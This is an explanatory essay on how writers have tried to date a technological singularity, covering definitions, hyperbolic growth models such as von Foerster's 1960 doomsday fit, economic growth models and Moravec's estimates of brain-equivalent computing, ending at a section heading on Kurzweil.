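# Forecasting the Date of a Technological Singularity, with the Case of The Matrix

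## What a technological singularity is and what it means to date one

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological change becomes too fast for humans to control or predict. In most accounts, it happens because machines become able to design better machines, so progress no longer depends on human researchers and may speed up sharply. Writers have proposed dates for it since the 1960s, based on growth curves, trends in computing power, models of AI research and surveys of experts. Some people have also looked to fiction, especially *The Matrix*, the 1999 film in which humanity creates AI early in the twenty-first century.

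Two people who give different years for the singularity may not disagree, because the word has had at least four meanings since the 1950s.

### Four versions of the event

In *John von Neumann*, a memoir published a year after his friend's death, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in how people live. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. Ulam describes the conversation in one sentence, which mentions neither thinking machines nor a date. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, usually, as *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) puts it, because it has shot off towards infinity. Near an *essential* singularity, the function does not approach any value, even infinity. Both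 men knew the mathematical term, but one reported sentence is too little to tell whether von Neumann meant it in that sense.

The statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism for a singularity in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though most later writers date it to 1965). The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of such a machine. By "ultraintelligent" Good meant far better than any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, the machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could do the same in turn, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

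The last step needs the extra premise that each improvement makes enough further improvement possible, because superhuman skill at design alone gets you only one better machine. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), an AI theorist who shares Good's picture, compares the process to a nuclear chain reaction, which takes off only if each event triggers more than one further event on average. If each improvement leads to 1.1 others of similar size, the process keeps growing, but at 0.9 it dies out after about ten improvements, including the first. The explosion may also be more than one event. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes a version driven by better software alone, one that also needs AI to improve chip technology, and a "full-stack" version in which AI must speed up chip production too. Factories take much longer to build than models take to train, so these versions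 would proceed at different speeds.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, cared more about what people could foresee. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes a point where "our models must be discarded" because greater-than-human minds are driving events. It lists four ways to get there: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. A singularity in Vinge's sense therefore requires superhuman intelligence, which he called its essence, but not necessarily a stand-alone AI. Without superhuman intelligence he expected only a glut of technical riches, and he thought von Neumann was still talking about ordinary progress. By Vinge's definition, the event in Ulam's memoir might happen without a singularity.

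In *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) defined the singularity as a "future period" of technological change so rapid and deep that it permanently transforms human life, and as the culmination of the merger of biological thinking with technology. On this view, Vinge's opaque wall depends partly on the observer. Kurzweil wrote that growth would look like a rupture in history to "unenhanced biological humanity", which implies that people who had merged their minds with machines might see something more continuous.

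Kurzweil's own forecasts show how far apart these events can be. Kurzweil (2006), in *Reinventing humanity*, expected "strong AI", his term for machine thinking that exceeds human thinking, around 2029, and machine intelligence that vastly exceeds biological intelligence by the mid-2040s. The publisher's copy for his later book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, gives three stages: AI above human level by the end of the 2020s, "superintelligent" AI during the 2030s, and direct connection between brains and AI by 2045. Only the last is called the singularity. According to AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, Kurzweil held that the early 2030s would not be a singularity because intelligence would not yet have expanded profoundly enough. So a reader who accepted all of Kurzweil's forecasts but used Vinge's definition should expect the singularity by the 2030s, and perhaps sooner. The often-quoted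 date of 2045 therefore depends on how the singularity is defined as well as on what machines are predicted to do.

Yudkowsky argued in 2007 that these ideas conflict in their strong forms, though their modest forms support one another. He sorted them into three schools. "Accelerating Change", with Kurzweil as its main advocate, holds that technology follows smooth curves, so people can predict AI's arrival with fair precision. "Event Horizon", Vinge's school, holds that nobody can predict anything about the world after smarter-than-human minds appear. "Intelligence Explosion" is the school of Good and of Yudkowsky himself. The conflict appears when someone describes 2099 by extending Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) past the arrival of superhuman AI. They are claiming to foresee what a smarter mind will do, which Vinge's school considers impossible.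 They are also assuming that minds running at the speed of transistors would keep to a timetable set by human engineers, which makes no sense if Good was right.

If Vinge's thesis is right, we can't describe life after the singularity, but we can still estimate the year in which the first superhuman mind will appear, as Vinge himself did.

### AGI and superintelligence

News reports and surveys often use two related terms in place of "singularity". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most intellectual work. Superintelligence is an intellect far beyond the best humans in nearly every field, which is close to Good's ultraintelligent machine. Both terms describe what a system can do, while a singularity is a change in the pace of change itself or in people's ability to follow it.

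AGI could arrive without a singularity. It might cost more to run than the researchers it replaces, or people might build it by a method they can't improve further. The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 2010, as Muehlhauser (2012) reports, that AI will lead to an intelligence explosion if people produce it by an "extendible method", one that they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Dating the singularity from a forecast of AGI therefore requires a further claim about what AGI does next and how quickly.

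The term "superintelligence" is also ambiguous. Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind that runs very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a mind that differs in kind. He asked whether speeding up a dog's mind enormously would ever lead it to a human insight. A forecaster who extrapolates computing speed is mostly forecasting weak superhumanity.

### Three growth curves

Most forecasts that give a date are based, explicitly or implicitly, on a growth curve. Here x is the quantity that is growing (population, output, computing power), t is time, and a is a positive constant.

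**Exponential growth** has a constant doubling time:

dx/dt = ax

**Hyperbolic growth** has a doubling time that keeps shrinking, because the growth rate itself rises with x. Here e is some number above zero:

dx/dt = ax^(1+e)

**Logistic growth** starts out almost exponentially and levels off at a ceiling K:

dx/dt = ax(1 − x/K)

Only the hyperbolic curve reaches infinity at a date. To see why, divide the hyperbolic equation by x^(1+e) and integrate from a starting value x₀ at time zero:

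x₀^(−e) − x^(−e) = e·a·t

As x grows without limit, x^(−e) shrinks to zero, so the left side never gets past x₀^(−e). The right side rises steadily with time and gets there at

t* = 1/(e·a·x₀^e)

This is the finite-time singularity. The same step with the exponential equation gives ln x − ln x₀ = at. The logarithm of x has no upper limit, so x would take infinite time to become infinite. On the logistic curve, growth falls to zero as x approaches K, and x never passes K.

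The doubling times show the same result more intuitively. With e = 1, a starting value of 1 and initial growth of 2% a year, the first doubling takes 25 years, the next 12.5 and the next 6.25. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into 50 years.

In the table below, all three curves start at 1 with growth of 2% a year. The hyperbolic curve has e = 1, and the logistic curve has a ceiling of 10.

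| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.22 |
| 20 | 1.49 | 1.67 | 1.48 |
| 40 | 2.23 | 5.00 | 2.13 |
| 49 | 2.66 | 50.00 | 2.48 |
| 50 | 2.72 | infinite | 2.52 |
| 100 | 7.39 | no value | 5.06 |
| 200 | 54.60 | no value | 9.04 |

After ten years the curves differ by less than 3%, so an error of that size in the data would hide which one the growth is following. By year 40 the hyperbola is easy to distinguish, but the exponential and logistic curves are still within 5% of each other, even though only the logistic curve has an upper limit.

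The date also depends on the definition. Yudkowsky mentions an old one from the Extropians, a futurist group, who placed the singularity at the moment when technology develops fastest, just before it starts to slow. He did not think much of this definition because the Extropians gave no argument for it. On the logistic curve in the table, development is fastest halfway to the ceiling, at about year 99. The hyperbola has its singularity at year 50, and the exponential curve has no special moment.

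That last point is a problem for anyone who wants to read a date off an exponential trend. An exponential has the same shape everywhere, so the apparent "knee of the curve", where Kurzweil says growth turns explosive, moves with the scale of the graph. To get a date, the forecaster has to pick a threshold, such as the computing power of a human brain. On a fast trend, the exact threshold matters little. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) uses processor performance that doubles every 18 months, and at that rate a tenfold error in the threshold shifts the date by less than five years. It is harder to judge whether the threshold is the right sort of thing to measure, and a more precise trend doesn't help with that.

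Growth can also outpace every exponential without ever reaching infinity. In Kendiukhov's example, the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of x, which produces a double exponential, the pattern Kurzweil says he often finds in technology. Successive doubling times then shrink roughly as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, and their sum has no limit. Kurzweil's singularity does not involve infinite growth either, since he says growth rates at that point "will still be finite".

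Kendiukhov separates a "weak" singularity, in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, from a "strong" one, in which it approaches infinity in finite time. In his worked example, human engineers improve AI exponentially from one hundredth of human level, and it reaches human level after about ten years. AI then takes over the engineering, growth becomes hyperbolic, and its intelligence becomes infinite about 2.2 years later. He offers these numbers only as an illustration. The gap between the two events is also sensitive to the exponent 1+e, and grows without limit as that exponent falls towards 1.

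### What a forecast claims, and when it is right

Kurzweil dates the singularity to 2045 without stating a margin of error. He almost certainly intended one, since he would not have considered a singularity in 2044 proof that he was wrong, but readers have to guess how wide it is.

Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, and a prediction of "within thirty years" can be repeated indefinitely. Vinge therefore named calendar years, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He did not give a numerical probability for that interval. Good, in a passage that Vinge quotes, came closer to giving a probability when he called an ultraintelligent machine "more probable than not" within the twentieth century.

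A fuller forecast is a probability distribution over all future years, with some probability left for "never". Its median is the year by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that a singularity ever happens and adds that, if it does, it is as likely to come before 2045 as after. Then 2045 is the median of a conditional forecast, one that holds only if a stated condition is met. Her probability of a singularity by 2045 is half of 70%, or 35%, so her overall median is later, and a headline that reports 2045 without the condition misstates her forecast.

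A conditional forecast can also be about one event following another. Vinge thought that once people could build a machine equal to a human, they could soon build a superior one. If nobody ever builds a machine equal to a human, his forecast is neither right nor wrong.

Any of these forecasts can come out right only if the forecaster says beforehand what observers would see. Vinge partly did this when he wrote that, if no singularity was coming, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because people would fail to automate the increasingly complex work of design. Kurzweil's standard of an irreversible transformation of human life is much looser, and two people who agreed on every fact about 2045 could still disagree about whether it had been met. If the event is clearly defined, a single date is right if the event falls within a margin stated in advance, and an interval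 is right if it contains the event, though a wide interval deserves less credit.

One outcome cannot show that 60% was the correct probability, so probability forecasts are usually scored in large groups. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. A singularity would presumably happen only once, so a forecaster's record has to come from predictions about smaller developments that come before it.

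The date from a hyperbolic formula cannot literally come true, because no population or economy becomes infinite. The formula must therefore stop describing the world on or before that date. Johansen and Sornette, whom Kendiukhov quotes, treat such singularities as idealisations that signal an abrupt "change of regime". On that reading, the forecast succeeds if growth departs from its old pattern at about the predicted time. But growth that levels off has also departed from its pattern, so a forecaster who does not specify the direction of the change in advance can claim a slowdown as a success.

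## Dates from the growth of world population and output

The best-known date from a hyperbolic formula is Friday 13 November 2026. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted a curve to two thousand years of world population in *Doomsday*, a short article in *Science*, and found that the curve reached infinity on that date. Heinz von Foerster was a physicist and cyberneticist at the University of Illinois, but the article is about overpopulation and does not discuss thinking machines. Later writers applied the same kind of mathematics to economic output and technology, and some got dates around the middle of this century.

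### The 1960 equation

The date depends on the assumption that people cooperate in ways that help the population grow. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food as they multiply, so their numbers level off along a logistic curve. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people can form larger and larger coalitions because they can talk to one another, until the whole species is in effect one player in a game against nature. A larger coalition copes better with hazards and may also improve living conditions, so each extra person slightly raises everyone else's chances of surviving and having children.

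The paper uses the word "productivity" for births minus deaths per person per year, which has nothing to do with economic productivity. It assumes that this rate, a, rises with the population N:

a = a₀N^(1/k)

Since the population grows by aN a year, this is the hyperbolic equation from the previous section with 1/k in place of e. Its solution is

N = K/(t₀ − t)^k

where t₀ is the year in which N becomes infinite. The paper calls that date "doomsday".

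To find the three unknown numbers, the team collected 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958, after throwing out any that seemed to be copies of one another. A least-squares fit gave

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

with an error of 5.5 years either way on the date. The estimates typically lie within about 7% of the curve, which is impressive for a formula with three adjustable numbers and a span that includes the fall of Rome, the Black Death and the Industrial Revolution. (How accurate the older estimates are is another matter.)

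The general formula also gives the doubling time. Write T for the number of years left until doomsday. The population doubles after a further D years if

K/(T − D)^k = 2K/T^k

Cancelling K, taking the k-th root and rearranging gives

D = T(1 − 2^(−1/k))

With k = 0.99, the doubling time is 0.50T, or about half of the time that remains. In 1960, with 67 years to go, the next doubling was due in about 34 years and the one after that about 17 years later. The scanned copy of the paper gives the coefficient as 0.445, which looks like a mistake, because the paper's general formula gives 0.50.

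### Why the exact day meant nothing

The figure 2026.87 falls in mid-November. With only two decimal places, it fits several neighbouring days equally well, including Friday the 13th. That day was also von Foerster's birthday, as IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026) points out. The fit allowed an error of about 2,000 days in each direction, and elsewhere the same article claims only to predict doomsday to within about ten years.

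Even the 5.5-year margin is too small, because it assumes that the hyperbola is the right curve. A change in the date can also be partly offset by a change in the exponent. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page with an interactive version of the model, suggests trying a doomsday around 2100 with k = 1.17, which also gives a reasonable fit by eye once the data include the decades after 1960.

To support their forecast, von Foerster and colleagues wrote that Charlemagne, with the evidence available in his time, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. But nobody had observed a doomsday to check these predictions against. The narrowing margins are some evidence that the estimate converges as data accumulate, but it could converge on a date when nothing happens.

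The researchers also ran the curve backwards, for fun, and found that it put a population of one about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began. They replied that the assumption about communication loses its meaning in the remote past. That is a fair answer, but the assumption could also fail for future dates, which lie outside the data too.

Probably no one at Illinois expected an infinite number of people. Time (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really believe in the infinity and was using the equation to draw attention to a serious problem. The subtitle of his own article makes the forecast conditional on growth continuing as it had for two millennia, and its last part proposes a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold the population steady by cutting the birth rate to about half. When critics wrote in, von Foerster and his co-authors defended the mathematics. Their 1962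 follow-up, which Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists among the exchanges, was titled "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies". A projection works out what follows if a trend continues, while a forecast adds that it will continue. Most readers took the original article as a forecast because its headline named a day.

### What the population did instead

The table compares the formula's values for the start of each year with two World Bank series, *Population, Total for World* and *Population Growth for World*.

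| Year | Formula (billions) | Recorded (billions) | Formula growth (% a year) | Recorded growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5 | no figure |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.7 | 1.4 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 5.9 | 1.2 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 14.4 | 1.0 |

Judged by population size alone, the formula did well for more than thirty years. According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), it beat most demographers' projections through the 1970s and 1980s. Its estimates in those decades were too low, and in the mid-1970s the real population was about 13% above the curve. The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that the population was still above the curve in 1994, halfway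 to the predicted doomsday. By then the gap was almost gone, and the curve overtook the population at about that time.

World population growth had already peaked at 2.1% in 1963 and fallen below the formula's rate around 1975. The lead built up in the 1960s kept the population ahead of the curve for almost twenty more years, which hid the slower growth. In 1987 *Science* published a piece by Umpleby titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The population was still ahead of schedule, but its growth rate had been behind for about twelve years.

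A simpler calculation makes the failure easier to see. If k is exactly 1, the growth rate equals 1/T, so the time left is one divided by the growth rate. The astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner did essentially this calculation for 1972, using a growth rate of just under 1.9% a year, and got 54 years, which again pointed to 2026. With the World Bank's growth rates, the 1990 rate gives 2047, the 2000 rate gives 2073, and the 2024 rate gives 2128. The predicted date therefore moved 81 years later over a period of 34 years, when it would have stayed the same if the population had followed a true hyperbola.

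The change came from women having fewer children. They had more than five on average in the 1960s and now have 2.3, according to Our World in Data's *Peak global population and other key findings* (2024). The demographer Dean Spears told Popular Science, in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026), that the 1960 paper was wrong about where population growth comes from. The population had grown because better nutrition, sanitation and medicine kept more children alive, not because people were having many more of them, and death rates can fall only so far. Once most children survive, parents tend to have fewer. Education, paid work and contraception then gave women more say over how many children to have.

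SciTechDaily instead says the world made the cut in births that the paper recommended, since the birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. But nobody built a global "peoplo-stat", and Spears thinks birth rates would probably have fallen even without coercive policies such as China's one-child rule. The better explanation is that the assumed link between more people and faster growth stopped holding as people became richer and healthier.

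The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) estimates the 2024 population at 8.2 billion, whereas the formula gives about 63 billion, and projects a peak of around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. The predicted doomsday has passed, and UA.News reported in *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026) that the predicted acceleration had not happened. The article called the model exponential, but an exponential model would not predict a doomsday. The paper's margin of error runs until 2032, but moving doomsday to that year and leaving the rest of the formula unchanged still gives about 25 billion people at the start of 2025, three times the actual number.

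### People as a source of ideas

The 1960 paper never explained in any detail why a larger population would grow faster. The economist Michael Kremer (1993) supplied a mechanism in *Population Growth and Technological Change*. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, a population twice as large will make inventions twice as fast, and everyone can use each invention.

In the simplest version of Kremer's model, output depends on technology A and population N, with a fixed amount of land:

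Y = A·N^α

where α is less than 1, because extra farmers on the same land add less and less. Kremer then assumes, following Malthus, that population rises until income per person falls back to subsistence. Income per person is A·N^(α−1). If that is constant, N^(1−α) must rise in proportion to A, so population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology. Finally, technology grows at a rate gN, because more people have more ideas. Putting these together gives

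(dN/dt)/N = gN/(1−α)

which makes dN/dt proportional to N². This is von Foerster's curve with k = 1, and it needs no coalitions against nature.

Kremer tested the relationship on population estimates going back to one million BC. He found that the annual growth rate rose by about half a percentage point for each additional billion people, nearly the same coefficient as von Hoerner's. He also used a natural experiment that began when melting ice sheets raised the seas and cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island from the connected landmass of Europe, Asia and Africa. If ideas come from people, the larger regions should have had better technology by the time Europeans arrived, and therefore denser populations. Density around 1500 did broadly follow that order, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. However, the sample is only five regions, and they differed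 in many ways besides size.

Kremer did not predict a singularity. In a fuller version of his model, fertility falls once incomes are high enough, which breaks the feedback loop between population and technology. The best-known theory of hyperbolic growth therefore also explains why that growth stopped, and anyone who uses it to date a singularity has to explain why falling fertility would not prevent one.

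In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel argued that figures for the distant past are largely guesswork. He found little evidence that growth had risen steadily with the size of the economy before the Industrial Revolution. A single large acceleration after a long period of slow growth can look like a hyperbola if you fit one smooth curve to the whole period. A hyperbola implies that growth will keep speeding up of its own accord, but forecasters can infer very little from a single jump about when the next one will come.

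### Dates from economic output

In *Finite-Time Singularity in the Dynamics of the World Population, Economic and Financial Indices* (2001), the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette also fitted hyperbolic curves, which reach infinity at a finite date, but they used economic output and stock-market indices as well as world population. They concluded that growth was compatible with a common critical date of 2052, give or take ten years.

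Johansen and Sornette knew that population growth had already peaked, around 1970 by their estimate, and concluded that the change of regime had begun. On that reading, even a slowdown before 2052 supports their date. The agreement between the series is weaker evidence than it seems, because population, output and share prices all depend on one another. The central date of 2052 is also 26 years later than that of the 1960 fit, a difference almost five times the error that von Foerster and colleagues gave.

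Robin Hanson, an economist, dropped the hyperbola. *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 2000) fits estimates of world output over two million years with a series of exponentials, each much faster than the one before. In one version the economy of hunter-gatherers doubled every 224,000 years, the farming economy every 909 years, and the industrial economy, once fully under way, every 6.3 years. (The world economy as a whole has not reached that last rate. At 3% growth a year, it takes about 23 years to double.)

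Growth became about 250 times faster in the first transition and about 140 times faster in the second. If a third transition were of similar size, the economy would double every nine to sixteen days. Hanson estimated that world output grew by a factor of a few hundred in each mode before the next one took over. From this he inferred, "weakly" in his own word, that a new mode might appear within the next century.

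Nothing becomes infinite in Hanson's account, so the slowdown since the 1960s is less of a problem for it than for a hyperbola. His account implies exponential growth at a fairly steady rate in the middle of a mode. But the pattern consists of two transitions, which can't tell us much about when a third would happen, or whether there will be one. The curve also doesn't show what would cause the change. For example, someone studying output in 1700 could not have predicted the steam engine from the figures.

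David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, returned to accelerating growth and dealt with a defect in all the earlier fits. A setback such as a plague or a war has lasting effects, because the next generation starts from a poorer world. The earlier fits had treated history as a smooth curve plus errors, as if output returned to the curve by the next observation.

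Roodman built the randomness into the growth process itself. At each moment, output grows at a rate that depends on its current size, a random shock pushes it up or down, and growth continues from the resulting level. Running this process many times from the present gives a probability distribution for the date when output reaches infinity, which is a large improvement on a single year with a margin of error. Using estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019, Roodman found a median date of 2047.

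The distribution still depends on the basic equation. Random shocks allow for bad luck, but not for the possibility that output no longer feeds back into growth as it once did. Roodman compared each period's growth with what the model predicted from earlier data. Growth was higher than predicted during the Industrial Revolution and lower in recent decades. If the shocks were independent, long runs of errors in the same direction should be uncommon, so this pattern is some evidence that the equation leaves out something important. Roodman took infinite output as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than standard growth models imply, not as a literal forecast, and thought that instability could end in collapse as well as explosion.

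### What an approaching singularity would do to the economy

One can also check economic statistics for signs that a singularity is close, rather than fit a curve to the distant past. William Nordhaus (2021), who won the 2018 Nobel prize in economics, did this in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* He defines a singularity as economic growth passing 20% a year because of advances in computing and AI.

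In Nordhaus's analysis, whether that can happen depends on how easily information technology can substitute for everything else. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 if machines can readily replace labour and below 1 if production needs both. The elasticity has a large effect on output when machines are plentiful. The table shows output as the number of machines grows and labour stays at one unit, assuming that machines and labour have equal weight and that one unit of each together produce one unit of output.

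| Machines | Output, elasticity 0.5 | Output, elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 30.25 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 2,550.25 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, adding machines can at most double output, because the work that still needs people limits production. With an elasticity of 2, output keeps rising as machines are added, and labour matters less and less.

The second case should be detectable long before growth reaches 20%. Owners of capital should receive a rising share of national income, information technology should make up a growing share of the capital stock, capital should grow faster than output, and productivity growth should speed up. A similar test for consumers is whether they spend a growing share of their money on the goods and services that computing makes cheaper. Nordhaus found that most of the tests were negative. Capital's share of income and information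 technology's share of the capital stock were rising, but too slowly to suggest that a singularity was near.

One reply is that these tests use data from an economy in which computers mostly helped people do their jobs. If AI later becomes able to do the jobs by itself, the elasticity will change, and a trend measured before the change would not reveal it. The logic seems right to me, so the tests are much better evidence that a singularity had not begun by the 2010s than that it won't begin in the 2030s. But someone who relies on this reply is forecasting a break with the economic record, so they can't also cite the record as support for the date.

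Growth figures would also give little warning. On a hyperbola with k = 1, an economy growing at 3% a year is 33 years from infinite output, and its growth passes 20% only five years before that point. World output has not been following such a curve, on which growth never slows as output rises. By Angus Maddison's estimates, output grew at nearly 5% a year between 1950 and 1973 and at about 3% over the following quarter of a century.

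### Whether AI could restore the feedback

The slowdown is the most serious objection to every date in this section derived from a hyperbola. Scott Alexander's *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019) accepts the slowdown and asks what would reverse it. For most of history, more people made more discoveries, and those discoveries fed more people. Around 1960 discoveries stopped leading to faster population growth, because richer societies no longer used their extra wealth to raise more children. The Industrial Revolution had partly made up for slower population growth by using machines to produce goods, but the machines didn't make discoveries, so population growth still limited the supply of researchers. AI that could do research would remove that limit, because money could buy computers that made discoveries, and those discoveries would make more money.

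Alexander called the argument very speculative and credited most of its good ideas to a conversation with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, according to the text accompanying the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2019) version.

A simple model shows why the idea is at least coherent. Suppose machines do all the work, including building more machines, so that output is Y = AK, where K is the stock of machines and A is the level of technology. If people invest a fixed fraction s of output in new machines, and machines don't wear out, the stock grows at the rate sA. With fixed technology, this growth is exponential. Each improvement in A raises the growth rate, whereas in an economy limited by a fixed number of workers, it would raise output only once. If the machines also do the research, more output allows more research, which raises A, and growth becomes hyperbolic again.

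Discoveries may well get harder to make. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that keeping up Moore's law had come to take about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. In the fully automated model, this delays the explosion but does not prevent it, because the number of machine researchers also grows faster and faster.

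The model's weak point is its assumption that machines can do all tasks. If even a few essential tasks still need people, 10,000 times as many machines only doubles output, as in the middle column of the table above. Jones and Christopher Tonetti argue in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that automation speeds up growth, but slowly, because the remaining human tasks are "weak links". Energy, raw materials and the time needed to build factories could limit growth in the same way, even if no tasks needed people.

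In *We Won't Be Missed*, Pascual Restrepo (2025) considers the opposite case, in which AGI can do all economically valuable work. The economy eventually automates every task that would otherwise limit its growth, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. Output then grows in line with computing power. That growth could be very fast, but it leads to a mathematical singularity, a date at which output becomes infinite, only if the growth of computing power itself keeps accelerating.

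GATE, a simulation model that the research group Epoch AI published in 2025, combines the computing power needed to develop AI with the gradual automation of tasks and the costs of investing quickly. Users can change the assumptions and see how the path of growth changes. This is a more useful way to study explosive growth than extending a curve from the Roman Empire, because the disputed quantities are explicit: how much computing power it takes to automate a task, how well machines can replace people, and how quickly investment can expand.

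Alexander's argument does not give a year either. If it is right, population and output could keep growing at their slower rates until machines can do the work of researchers. The date of a singularity would then depend on progress in AI, which historical figures for population and output do not measure.

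## Dates from computing power and lists of milestones

Computing power is more closely connected with AI than population or output is, and it has grown fairly regularly for decades. A forecaster can estimate how much computing a human brain does, work out when a machine that does as much will be affordable, and treat that year as the arrival date of human-level AI. The roboticist Hans Moravec popularized this calculation, and Kurzweil's dates of 2029 and 2045 rest partly on his own version of it. Other forecasters have used lists of major historical events, which seem to come at shorter and shorter intervals.

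### The price of a brain

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started with the retina, because robot vision programs already did a similar job. The retina reports on edges and motion at about a million points in the image, roughly ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions to produce one such report, so matching the retina takes

1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions a second

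The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain should take 100 trillion (10¹⁴) instructions a second. This assumes that brain tissue does about as much computing for its size as the retina does.

Moravec offered chess as a check on the estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had special chips that did the work of a general-purpose computer running 3 trillion instructions a second. That is about 1/30 of the estimate, and Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of 1/30. But nobody had measured that efficiency. If it were 1/3,000, the same match would support an estimate 100 times larger.

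The remaining step is to choose a price. The largest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of 100 of Moravec's estimate, but he doubted that anyone would use a twenty-million-dollar machine to imitate one person. He expected human-like machines to make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000. The wait for such a machine is

years = doubling time × log₂(power needed / power available)

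Computers doubled in capacity every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. Moravec concluded that, at the latest rate, suitable machines would appear in the 2020s.

Even over a few doublings, the assumed doubling time can change the forecast date by years. Grace (2015) read Moravec's trend line as giving about 2.3 trillion instructions a second for $1,000 in 2015, and found that real prices were within a factor of about three of the line. Starting from the line's 2015 value, a brain's worth of computing was 5.4 doublings away, and would arrive in 2020 with a doubling time of 12 months, in 2023 with 18 months and in 2026 with 24 months.

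Moravec had been making such estimates since the 1970s. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) reports that in 1974 he thought a project on the scale of the Apollo moon programme could connect enough chips in about ten years, for a few billion dollars. By the end of that decade, he expected to wait about twenty years for a supercomputer. In *Mind Children* (1988), he scaled up from the retina by counting neurons, which gave 10 trillion operations a second, and predicted that a $10,000 computer would reach that speed by about 2020 or 2030. In *Robot* (1999), he scaled up by volume instead, which raised the estimate to 100 trillion, and predicted that a $1,000 computer would reach it by about 2030.

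Between the two books, the amount of computing that he required per dollar rose a hundredfold. With an 18-month doubling time, that should have delayed the date by ten years, but the date hardly moved because newer data showed the cost of computing falling faster than before. Since two large revisions happened to cancel out, the agreement between the books doesn't show that either estimate was reliable.

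### If the brain is a thousand times more powerful

If Moravec's estimate is too low by a factor of 1,000, or about ten doublings, his human-equivalent machine is delayed by ten doubling times. With yearly doublings, it arrives in the 2030s instead of the 2020s. If computing power doubles only every two years from the 2020s on, it arrives in the 2040s.

The table also gives the delay for larger errors. The last column has the figures from Kurzweil's 2005 book, which are lower because he expects the doubling time to keep shrinking.

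| Brain estimate too low by a factor of | Delay, doubling every 12 months | Delay, every 18 months | Delay, every 24 months | Delay according to Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 years | 15 years | 20 years | about 8 years |
| 1 million | 20 years | 30 years | 40 years | about 15 years |
| 1 billion | 30 years | 45 years | 60 years | about 21 years |

This tolerance for error is the method's best feature, because neuroscientists disagree about what the brain computes. A forecaster can be wrong by a factor of 1,000 and still get the right half-century. However, this works only if the trend continues through the extra years. If progress stalls before the machine reaches the larger target, the delay has no upper limit.

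Moravec defended the trend by pointing to earlier false alarms. In the mid-1970s, experienced engineers wrote that chips were near their limits, because the smallest features were approaching three micrometres, barely larger than the wavelength of the light used to make them. Manufacturers switched to shorter wavelengths, improved their materials and designs, and progress sped up. There were similar warnings in 1996. That history is a good reason to distrust engineers who announce the end of progress, but it covers only a few decades, and physical limits are still real even though people have predicted them too early.

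### Kurzweil's 2029 and 2045

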